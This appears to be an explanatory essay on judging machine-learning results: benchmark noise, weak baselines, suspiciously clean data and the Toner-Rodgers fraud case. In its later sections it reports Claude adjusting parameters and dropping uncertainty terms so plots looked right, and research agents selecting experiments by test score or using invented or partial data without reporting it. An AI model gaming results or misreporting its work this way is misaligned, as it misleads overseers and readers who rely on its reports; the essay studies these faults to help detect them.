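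He also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here δ is the true gain, *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For the models with a correlation of 0.5, *v* is 105/500 = 0.21. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes about 1,830 questions, and a 1-point gain takes about 16,500.

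### Chance in the training run

The trained models have been fixed so far, but retraining with a different seed changes the model too. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much results vary on five tasks, including labelling images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds for each. The random choice of training and test examples contributed the most variance. The starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally contributed less than half as much. The test set's limited size explained the variance from the choice of examples well, so the simple standard error formula is a good first guess even when models are retrained.

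Bouthillier and colleagues also found that, in published records, the average improvement was about two standard deviations of a single run. Suppose a field accepts a new method whenever one run of it beats one run of the baseline by at least that much. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one run, so a method that is no better than the baseline passes about 8% of the time. A method that is better by 0.95 standard deviations on average, enough for one run of it to beat one run of the baseline three times in four, passes only 23% of the time. The team's simulations gave similar figures, with about 10% false positives and 75% false negatives. This rule therefore rejects most modest real improvements as well as most useless methods.

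Almost nobody can train a language model 200 times. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the variation between runs from a single run, using how much the score moves between its last few checkpoints. To test this, they trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. On benchmarks where scores moved more between late checkpoints, they also tended to vary more between these models (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a billion-parameter model's scores ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, so a 1-point gain there could come from when training happened to stop.

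A benchmark can have little noise and still be of little use for comparing models. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, has little noise, but models of similar size score close together on it. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread between models by the noise and found that this ratio predicted fairly well whether the ranking of small models would hold for larger ones (a correlation of 0.79). Neither quantity predicted it well by itself. The ratio of spread to noise may be part of what researchers learn when they come to take a 1-point gain seriously on one benchmark and dismiss it on another.

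### What claimed improvements amount to when others retest them

Noise determines the smallest gain an experiment can detect. To judge whether a larger gain is plausible, a researcher also needs to know roughly how much earlier methods improved results, which papers tend to overstate. Several teams have therefore reimplemented many published methods and compared them under the same conditions.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They used a model with 223 million parameters and found that most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The best change that added no parameters was SwiGLU, a different formula inside each layer, which lowered the final loss by 0.049, from 1.838 to 1.789.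 Many later models adopted it. A few other changes lowered the loss more but used extra parameters or computation.

Narang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rate) for every method, but some methods may need different ones. They argued that a really useful change should not depend on careful tuning. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had done poorly. Its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. This one example can't show whether tuning would matter for the rest of the 40 methods. A further problem is that several of the changes that did help came from the same codebase the team used, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the surrounding program.

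Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 mostly newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged the scores over 12 benchmarks. Six changes scored noticeably above the baseline, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. But with 19 tests at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Only two of the six passed a stricter threshold that allows for this. One of the two, HybridNorm, then broke down at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds the team tried.

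Even the stricter threshold may be too low. Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from three runs of the baseline, which had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and treated that figure as exact, although three runs give only a rough estimate. Once that uncertainty is included, a single new run would have to beat the baseline's average by about 1.0 point to be significant, and none of the 19 did. The best-supported change is Softpick, which lets the model ignore some earlier tokens completely. When the team trained it with three seeds, it kept an average lead of 0.9 points (p = 0.005).

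Their results also show that judging by loss alone can be misleading. Replacing one step of the transformer with a sigmoid function raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) addressed the tuning objection. An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a model's weights, and most language-model projects use AdamW, a version of Adam. Inventors of newer optimizers had claimed that theirs train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The team compared ten of them with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they started each optimizer from settings close to its inventors' own, varied one hyperparameter at a time, and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For larger models,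 they retuned only the settings that had mattered, or predicted good values from the smaller ones.

"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" measured each optimizer's speed-up by estimating how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size it no longer improved benchmark scores. With eight times the usual amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon, one of the best newer optimizers, averaged 66.98. The paper did not test larger models, and the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon, so the advantage may not disappear in every case.

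A speed-up of 1.1 sounds more impressive than the loss it saves. The precise version of the Chinchilla formula gives the conversion for a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens:

| Equivalent speed-up | Reduction in final loss |
|---|---|
| 1.007 times | 0.001 nats |
| 1.1 times | 0.013 nats |
| 1.4 times | 0.044 nats |
| 2 times | 0.085 nats |

Someone who reports that a new optimizer lowers the loss of such a model by 0.2 nats is therefore claiming far more than any of these optimizers delivered. A gain of 0.02 nats would be ordinary, and readers should mainly ask about seeds and tuning.

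### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

The new optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but many papers reported a factor of two. Wen and colleagues found that the difference came mostly from poorly tuned baselines. Many of the papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. On a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

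A poorly tuned baseline multiplies the real gain from a new method. Suppose a new optimizer is really 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, but the AdamW in the paper needs 1.8 times as much data as a well-tuned one. The measured speed-up is then 1.1 × 1.8 = 1.98. Every number in the paper can be correct, and repeating the runs with more seeds will reproduce the gain because AdamW is poorly tuned in all of them.

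This can happen without any intention to deceive. Researchers spend weeks on their own method, adjusting it when it does badly. They often run the baseline only once, with settings from an older paper, and have little reason to investigate if the baseline does badly. Giving both methods the same settings doesn't fix this, because different optimizers need different settings. For example, the best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer.

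Careful teams can also overestimate an improvement. The team behind Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up, tuned the learning rate of the AdamW baseline. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which according to Wen and colleagues made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

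*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) gives other examples of weak baselines. When Anthropic released Claude 3, it compared the model with GPT-4, although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. Google compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score that used no such vote. The paper also cites a finding that 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beats standard methods for solving certain physics equations used a weak baseline. It collects examples and does not try to measure how common the problem is across the field. Reporting only the best of several runs adds to the problem.

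An experienced reader often looks at the baseline's score before the new method's. If other groups have published a better score for the same baseline on the same test, the gain may come only from tuning the new model better than the baseline. Readers who have never tuned that baseline may not know what it should score.

### What to make of a three-point gain

Suppose the true gains from a certain kind of change scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true gain is the measured gain multiplied by 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. For a measured gain of 3 points, the best estimate is therefore 0.6 points.

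A newcomer who thinks that real gains have a standard deviation of 3 points would multiply the observed 3-point gain by 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9 and estimate a real gain of 2.7 points. Both people see the same result and know how noisy it is, so their estimates differ only because their tacit priors do.

Testing on more questions and with more seeds might cut the noise to 0.25 points. If the gain is still 3 points, the experienced researcher's estimate rises to 2.4, but she should also grow suspicious, because 3 points is six times the standard deviation of the real gains she expects and chance can no longer explain it. The calculation leaves out faults in the experiment, which she would suspect first under Twyman's law. It may also shrink real breakthroughs too much, because a bell curve makes them look rarer than they are.

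### A paper about 0.001

AI agents do not always apply such expectations. One user of Anthropic's Claude models complains online that Claude often proposes writing a paper about a technique that lowers the training loss by 0.001. The user adds that Claude usually notices the problem if it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the technique had no effect.

The comment doesn't include the noise level of those runs, but Narang and colleagues' baseline provides a rough estimate. Its loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across five runs stopped an eighth of the way through training. With that much noise, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 0.001 about 89% of the time. Detecting a true difference of 0.001 with 80% probability would take about 390 runs of each version. Longer training or a larger model may reduce the noise, but a gain of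 0.001 would still be worth only about 0.7% more data. Wen and colleagues ignored changes three times as large when they tuned their optimizers.

A person who has watched the loss move by 0.005 for no reason would probably not calculate anything here. An agent can easily do the calculation if someone remembers to ask for it, so this is one expectation that may not require years of experience.

### A hundredfold speed-up

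The opposite mistake is to accept a gain that is far too large. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana claimed some of its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outsiders who ran them soon found some of the speed-ups were not real, and traced the error to the evaluation.

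The evaluation compared each kernel's output with the correct answer, which standard code had just computed. That answer could still be in the chip's memory. A kernel that did almost none of the work could return the leftover answer, and the evaluation would record it as correct and extremely fast. Sakana acknowledged the flaw.

Someone used to writing kernels has good reason to doubt such a figure before looking at any code. A kernel has to read its inputs and write its result, and a chip can move only so much data per second. If an operation moves 2 gigabytes and the chip can move 2,000 gigabytes per second, the operation takes at least 1 millisecond. If the standard code takes 1.5 milliseconds, no correct kernel that moves the same data can be more than 1.5 times as fast.

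A similar limit applies to whole training runs. If one operation takes 20% of the time and becomes 100 times as fast, the run takes 0.8 + 0.002 = 0.802 of its former time, so it is only about 1.25 times as fast.

Large speed-ups are possible when the original code is wasteful, and Anthropic has reported a 52-fold one from its own model. Whether a claimed speed-up is plausible therefore depends on how wasteful the baseline was. Specialists have spent years optimizing the standard kernels for common operations, which leaves little room for a 100-fold speed-up.

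### A probe that is right 99% of the time

The same reasoning applies in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers in this field often train probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Suppose a report claims that a probe distinguishes honest from deceptive answers with 99% accuracy. This could mean that the model has a clear internal signal for deception, but there are more ordinary explanations:

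| Ordinary explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| 99% of the examples are honest, so a probe that always answers "honest" scores 99% | Accuracy on honest and deceptive examples separately |
| Every deceptive example includes an instruction to lie, and the probe detects the instruction | Examples with the same instruction but different behaviour |
| The examples come from a few templates that appear in both training and test data | A test on templates that the probe has never seen |
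| The probe reads 4,096 activations but has only 1,000 examples, enough freedom to fit even random labels, and the score comes from its training data | Accuracy on new examples, and again after shuffling the training labels |
| The team tried 40 layers of the model and chose the best one by its test score | A new test set for the chosen layer |

Near-perfect accuracy can also be genuine. A probe that identifies the language of a text should be right almost every time, because the text makes the answer obvious. For a probe that detects deception, a useful baseline is a classifier that only counts the words in the same text. If the probe scores 99% and the baseline scores 98%, reading the activations has added one point, which is two answers on a test of 200 examples.

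## When is a result too clean?

A modest gain can be suspicious too. Suppose a report claims that a new method adds about 2 points on every benchmark, in every subgroup and with every seed. Any one of these gains would be plausible, but real results vary more than that.

Real results vary, partly because small tests have sampling noise and partly because of the experiments themselves. A method may help with long texts but not short ones, a run may crash, or a benchmark's answer key may contain errors. Many faults remove this variation. For example, a program may evaluate the same saved model five times, or a researcher may leave out runs whose results differed from the rest. People who invent numbers also tend to make them too regular. A very regular result is therefore evidence of a fault, just as a very large gain is.

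### Scores that cannot exist

The simplest check is to work out by division whether a score is possible on a test of that size. On a test with 40 questions, each question is worth 2.5 percentage points. A model that answers 33 correctly scores 82.5%, and one that answers 34 correctly scores 85%, so no model can score 83.7%. Psychologists apply the same check to averages from questionnaires and call it the GRIM test.

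An impossible score can have an innocent explanation. The report may give the wrong number of questions, since 36 correct answers out of 43 would be 83.7%. The graders may have given partial credit, or the score may be a weighted average of several categories. Averaging over seeds could also explain the score, but with correct rounding, it takes at least 13 runs of 40 questions to reach an average of 83.7%. Two runs are enough if the program cuts off digits instead of rounding, because they can average 83.75%, which it would print as 83.7%.

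The check gets weaker as tests get longer. With 40 questions, only 41 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place are possible, so an invented figure would pass about 4% of the time. With 500 questions it would pass half the time, and with 1,000 or more it would always pass.

### Too many successes

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a report describes five independent studies with 60% power each, the most likely outcome is three successes. All five succeed only 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time, even if the effect is real. A reader who sees five out of five should ask whether the report left out studies that failed.

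That is little more than a reason to ask questions, because about one in thirteen honestly reported sets of five results would look the same. A longer run of successes is stronger evidence. If twenty studies each have 80% power, the level used in Miller's formula for test length, they will all succeed only 1.2% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the studies are independent, but a single model's benchmark scores are not. If one run produces an unusually good model, it may do better on all 12 benchmarks, so winning on all 12 is much less surprising than the calculation implies. Readers also have to estimate the power. If they base the estimate on the reported effects, it will usually be too high, because published effects tend to be exaggerated, and a suspicious list of results will then look normal.

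### Too little spread

If runs with five different seeds give the same final loss to four decimals, the program probably never applied the seed. With a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs, as in Narang and colleagues' baseline, five independent runs would all round to the same four decimals about twice in a billion attempts. Usually the script reads the seed but doesn't pass it to the random-number generator, or a later line resets it, or the evaluation loads the same saved model each time. The score may still be right, but it comes from one run rather than the five the team thinks it has.

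The spread between scores can also be too small without being zero. Suppose a team tests a model on five different sets of 1,000 film reviews, and its true accuracy is 86.5%. Each score has a standard error of 1.08 points. If the five scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, chance would produce agreement that close only about once in 7,000 times. This calculation applies only when each score comes from different reviews. Five models that label the same 1,000 reviews can agree more closely, because the same hard reviews affect all their scores.

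Plots allow a similar check. About a third of measurements should lie more than one standard error from the true curve. The chance that 20 independent points all lie within one standard error of it is about 1 in 2,000. Fitting the curve to those points makes this somewhat more likely.

The statistician Ronald Fisher made this kind of argument famous in 1936, when he re-examined Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, the founding work of genetics. Fisher used a statistic called chi-squared to measure how far Mendel's counts were from the predicted ratios. For the number of comparisons he made, it should have been near 84, but it was about 42. Honest counts would match the predictions this closely only about 7 times in 100,000.

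One set of counts bothered Fisher more because it matched the wrong prediction. Mendel wanted to know which of 600 plants with a dominant trait were pure rather than hybrid, so he grew ten offspring from each and called a plant pure if all ten showed the trait. A third of the plants, or 200, should have been pure, and he reported 201. But all ten offspring of a hybrid show the trait by chance 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% of the time, so about 222 plants should have looked pure. Fisher suspected an assistant who knew what Mendel expected. Later authors have proposed innocent explanations.

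In *Just Post It*, Simonsohn (2013) applied the argument to the work of two contemporary psychologists, in which the averages or standard deviations of different groups of participants were far too similar. He simulated how often random samples would agree so closely, then found further anomalies in the raw data. Both psychologists had left their universities by the time his paper appeared. As the title suggests, he recommends that journals and authors publish the raw data.

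### A study in which almost everything worked

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, appeared to have found out whether experience helps scientists judge what an AI proposes. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that gave 1,018 materials scientists a tool for generating recipes for new compounds. The company had supposedly introduced the tool to 221 teams in three waves, in random order, so the teams still waiting served as a comparison.

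Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes. The output of the most productive tenth rose by 81%, while the bottom third gained little. Toner-Rodgers attributed more than 80% of this difference to judgement. In his account, the best scientists recognised the tool's promising suggestions, while the others wasted time testing bad ones.

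MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the study or in the truth of the research. The study should therefore not count as evidence for or against the claim that expertise helps people judge AI output, though it would have been the best direct evidence for that claim if it had been genuine.

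Many well-informed people had believed the paper. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called it "fantastic", and the labour economist David Autor said he was "floored", according to the materials scientist Ben Shindel in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* Both economists were mentors of Toner-Rodgers at MIT. The leading economics journal had reportedly invited him to revise and resubmit. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds that the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service referred to the paper. Two weeks before the disavowal, Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) repeated the findings and suggested that the top scientists did so well because they had "the intuition to toss aside the AI's worst ideas".

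Almost every test in the study succeeded. Toner-Rodgers reported six measures of the new materials' quality and five of their novelty, and marked the tool's effect as statistically significant on all eleven. He also marked it as significant in almost every reanalysis that used a different statistical method. He reported some null results, but several of them supported his argument. Judgement did not correlate with confusion about the tool, trust in its suggestions or the type of material, which ruled out three rival explanations.

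The test for too many successes is not decisive here. Eleven independent studies with 80% power would all succeed 9% of the time, and these eleven measures overlapped, so the chance of all eleven succeeding was higher. Checking the printed significance levels reveals more. An estimate divided by its standard error should be at least 1.64 for significance at the 10% level, 1.96 for 5% and 2.58 for 1%.

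| Reported effect of the tool | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio | Printed level | Level the ratio supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials discovered, no controls | 0.195 | 0.105 | 1.9 | 1% | 10% |
| Prototypes, no controls | 0.024 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 5% | 10% at best |
| Quality, atomic properties | 0.066 | 0.032 | 2.1 | 1% | 5% |
| Quality, large-scale properties | 0.034 | 0.003 | 11.3 | 5% | 1% |

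The same three standard errors (0.092, 0.022 and 0.010) appear under two different statistical methods, although one expresses effects as counts and the other on a logarithmic scale. The third wave had 195 scientists in 41 teams, an average of 4.76 per team, but the printed average is 4.78, which would require 196 scientists. These slips don't prove that anyone invented data, since honest drafts contain similar ones. They do show that some of the results looked tidy only because of how they were labelled, which a reader could have discovered with a calculator and no knowledge of materials.

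### Who noticed, and when

The first doubts on record came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, according to Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. The technology seemed to him too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. These doubts had little to do with statistics. Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, so his first objection looks very much like a tacit prior about what a model of that period could do.

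The two professors investigated and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. Meanwhile, Corning had filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Corning and 3M both told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. The reporters also compared two earlier drafts. Between the April 2024 draft and the September one, the number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 to 221, and the AI's share of idea generation fell from over three-quarters to 57%. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. MIT has kept the findings of its review confidential and did not say in its statement that he had invented the data.

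Shindel's post on The BS Detector contains the objections that required knowledge of materials. Few companies spread their research as evenly over metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials as the paper reported. Toner-Rodgers had combined each compound's properties into one quality score, but some properties vary over several orders of magnitude and would dominate the score. An industrial laboratory would probably care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture. Shindel thought the nearest thing to a smoking gun was the plot of how closely new compounds resembled known ones. It put very different classes of material on a single scale without explaining how, and its shape was eerily similar to a plot for drugs in another paper that Toner-Rodgers had cited.

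He also found the tidiness suspicious. He argued that randomised trials on such a complex subject should give more ambiguous results, but here every line of inquiry had a clear answer. Even a round of layoffs, which happened to fall in the last month of the data, supported the theory, because 83% of the dismissed scientists came from the quarter with the weakest judgement.

But Shindel published all this on the day of MIT's statement. He admits that he had seen the press coverage months earlier, thought the results sounded reasonable and never opened the paper. The only materials specialist he credits with early scepticism is Robert Palgrave, who objected when the paper came out that a material's novelty is hard to define. Listing a study's flaws is much easier after learning that it is unsound, and other readers who thought this one looked fine have no reason to write about it now. The case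 is therefore good evidence that specialists could explain what was wrong with the study, but not that they would have caught it unprompted.

### An uncertainty band that looked right

In a second case, an expert caught the fault himself during the work. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. Anthropic published his account in March 2026. Schwartz gave the model only written instructions and edited none of its files. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

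The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched what Schwartz expected.

Then he read the draft properly and questioned a term that seemed off. Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". As he kept looking, he found more places where Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the error. They spent a couple more days on corrections, until further requests to check the draft turned up nothing new.

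The plot with the uncertainty band dates from this stage. Physicists often produce such a band by repeating a calculation with slightly different settings, which wouldn't matter if the calculation were exact, and seeing how far the prediction moves. Schwartz had asked for three standard kinds of variation, called hard, jet and soft. Claude had dropped the hard variations as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

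Leaving out one source of uncertainty can make a prediction look much more precise than it is. Suppose the three kinds move the prediction by 6%, 3% and 2%, and combine like independent errors. The full uncertainty is √(6² + 3² + 2²) = 7%. Leaving out the largest gives √(3² + 2²) = 3.6%, about half the full uncertainty.

Schwartz writes that the plots were "too good", but he does not explain what first made him doubt the band. He had already caught Claude adjusting other results, so he had reasons for suspicion besides the look of the plot. After this he concluded that he would have to check every step himself. The correct version, which took many more checks, looked similar to the faked one, so a reader who saw only the first plot in a finished paper would have had very little reason to suspect it.

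The most serious error was in the factorization formula on which the whole paper rested. This formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, and Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural rather than suspiciously clean, and Schwartz admits that even he did not spot the error right away. He then needed hours to verify that this was the problem. After he gave Claude a short instruction to derive one of the parts again from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it.

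Claude had not found the error alone, and it could not identify which checks to run. Schwartz had to take it through the standard checks in his field, and each exposed more bugs. He also had GPT and Gemini check the details. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but in a few places they had all missed the same terms.

This is one expert's account of one project, on the website of the company that sells the model, and it cannot include any errors he missed. Still, it illustrates the difference between suspecting an error and finding it, two abilities that are easy to confuse. A sense that something was off was enough to make him question a term or a plot, but to find the wrong formula he needed to know the physics well enough to work out the right one.

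### Honest tidiness and careful forgery

Some results should be clean. On a test with a million questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of only 0.05 points, so two such tests will often agree to within a tenth of a point. A correct sorting program sorts every list correctly. A language model that always picks the most probable token should give nearly identical answers whatever the seed, though it would be a mistake to present five such runs as five independent measurements. When an effect is strong enough to give each study 99.9% power, 20 studies out of 20 will succeed 98% of the time.

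Among 10,000 sound reports, about ten will show agreement so close that the chance of it in any one report is one in a thousand. Anyone who screens many reports therefore needs a stricter threshold, as with the 19 transformer changes.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a result is genuine, because a forger can add noise. One line of code can draw five accuracies with an average of 86.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Rounding each accuracy to match a whole number of correct answers makes the values possible, and adding a failed experiment or two removes the excess of successes. Someone inventing figures by hand may not think of this, but an AI agent can write such code as easily as any other code.

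Raw data are harder to fake than reported scores because they have to agree in many places. Five real training runs leave five loss curves, five sets of saved weights and each model's answer to every test question. The answers must add up to the reported scores, and the saved weights must produce those answers when somebody else runs them.

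## Which faults in AI-run research can a reader see in the report?

An AI agent that runs experiments leaves behind code, data files and run logs, but most readers see only the report. Whether they can detect a fault there depends on how it affected the numbers.

| Trace in the report | Example | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible number | 83.7% on a test with 40 questions | Arithmetic |
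| An improbable number | A small model that beats word-counting by 13 points | An idea of what sound results look like |
| An ordinary number, produced the wrong way | A gain of 0.8 points that comes from the best of ten runs | The code or the run logs |

The same figure can belong in different rows for different readers. An accuracy of 100% is improbable to a reader who trusts the test's answer key, but practically impossible to one who knows that a fifth of its answers are wrong.

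A reader's intuition about which results are plausible helps most when a number is improbable. When a faulty experiment produces an ordinary number, that intuition misleads the reader, who sees about what she expected and reads on. The faked uncertainty band in Schwartz's physics project was a fault of this kind, because it looked similar to the correct one.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose the student with the film reviews changes a setting that makes no difference. She trains the model with ten seeds, and the accuracies scatter around 86.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If she reports only the best run, what will the paper show?

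If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the chance that one run falls below a value x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x), and the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. The highest of the ten is therefore 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the paper will typically report about 87.3%, a gain of 0.8 points from a change that has no effect.

The comparison with a baseline is also unfair. If she runs an equally good baseline once, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the best of her ten has a 10 in 11 chance of beating the baseline.

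| Runs tried | Average lead of the best run | Lead in points | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.3 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 | 99% |

The best run's lead grows slowly with the number of runs, so even an agent that tries 100 will rarely produce a gain large enough to look strange. A good idea might also bring a gain of 0.8 points. In the 2026 retest of transformer changes by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, the six changes that noticeably beat the baseline gained 0.4 to 0.9 points. If gains of this size are about as common in sound reports as in reports of a best run, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one barely changes the chance of a fault.

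Every number in such a report can be true, but the report is misleading because it leaves out nine runs. Training the model again with new seeds would expose this, because the average score would fall back to 86.5%. The student could also have chosen her run using the validation reviews and then scored it once on the test reviews, which would have given an unbiased score.

### Two research programs and a hidden rule

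*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether AI agents select results in this way. It examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that can take a research task and produce a finished paper without human help. The language models inside them might have memorised any public dataset, so the team invented a task. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape, determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject".

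To test whether the programs used test scores to select experiments, the team took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their training and validation scores. The test scores originally followed the same ranking. The team then made a second version that reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A program that ignored test scores would choose the same candidate in both versions. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked candidate in 78.5% of 200 trials with the original scores and in 43.5% with the reversed ones. The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%. With the reversed scores, it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores but the best test score 49% of the time, a candidate it never chose with the original scores.

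Choosing the best test score among five equally good candidates raises the reported score by 1.16 standard deviations on average. This requires no deception by either program, because the part that scores candidates receives the test results along with its other inputs.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the programs favour easy tests. They offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names, gave the best previous score on each, and asked the programs to choose four. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the previous scores and 18% when it couldn't.

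In a third experiment, the team gave both programs two equally reasonable ways of scoring, one based on shapes and one on colours, and corrupted the test labels so that one score came out lower. The team found no sign that either program deliberately picked the method that gave the higher score. But Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and both scores in 17 of the 20 runs where they listed it second. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of its 40 runs and used other measures instead, such as the training loss.

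The remaining experiment tested for data leakage. The team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had found the exact rule would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had trained on the test answers. Neither program did, but in seven of the 40 runs they used only part of the data or made up new data, and they did not always report this in their papers. Agent Laboratory left it out of both of its papers from such runs.

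The same fault produced very different scores across those seven runs. Four scored between 97% and 100%. The programs had received the 70% or 80% ceiling as the best previous result, so a reader who saw that comparison would be suspicious, and one who knew about the flipped labels would be certain something was wrong. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of honesty in AI research agents, similarly counts unexplained accuracy well above 70% as fabrication on a task with a 70% ceiling.

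The other three scores were 66% against a ceiling of 70%, 71% against 70%, and 80.3% against 80%. Few readers would find these suspicious. The 71% came from a run that used only a subset of the data. On a random subset of 500 examples, for instance, a perfect model's score would have a standard error of 2 points, so 71% would be unremarkable. The 66% came from a run with invented data, but it was below the best previous result, so few readers would look for cheating.

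### How much a language model could detect from the paper

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults with and without the logs and code. No human took the test. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and gave the model rules on what to look for. Each cell below gives the result from the paper alone, then from the paper, logs and code together.

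| Fault | Accuracy | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misuse of scoring measures | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

From the paper alone, the model did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) quotes similar overall accuracies, 53.7% and 81.5%, from a 2026 version of the study.

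The figures for data leakage come from a fault the team inserted by hand, because the programs had not leaked any test data on their own. The team changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. Luo and colleagues do not describe any change to the papers. If the papers were left unchanged, they contained no trace of the leakage, and even a very experienced researcher would have scored 50%. Real leakage usually raises the reported score, sometimes enough to look odd, as the student's 97% did.

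Even with logs and code, the model was unreliable, raising a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one real project in five had a given fault and the model flagged 78.3% of those, only about 39% of its warnings would be right (0.2 × 0.783 / (0.2 × 0.783 + 0.8 × 0.30)).

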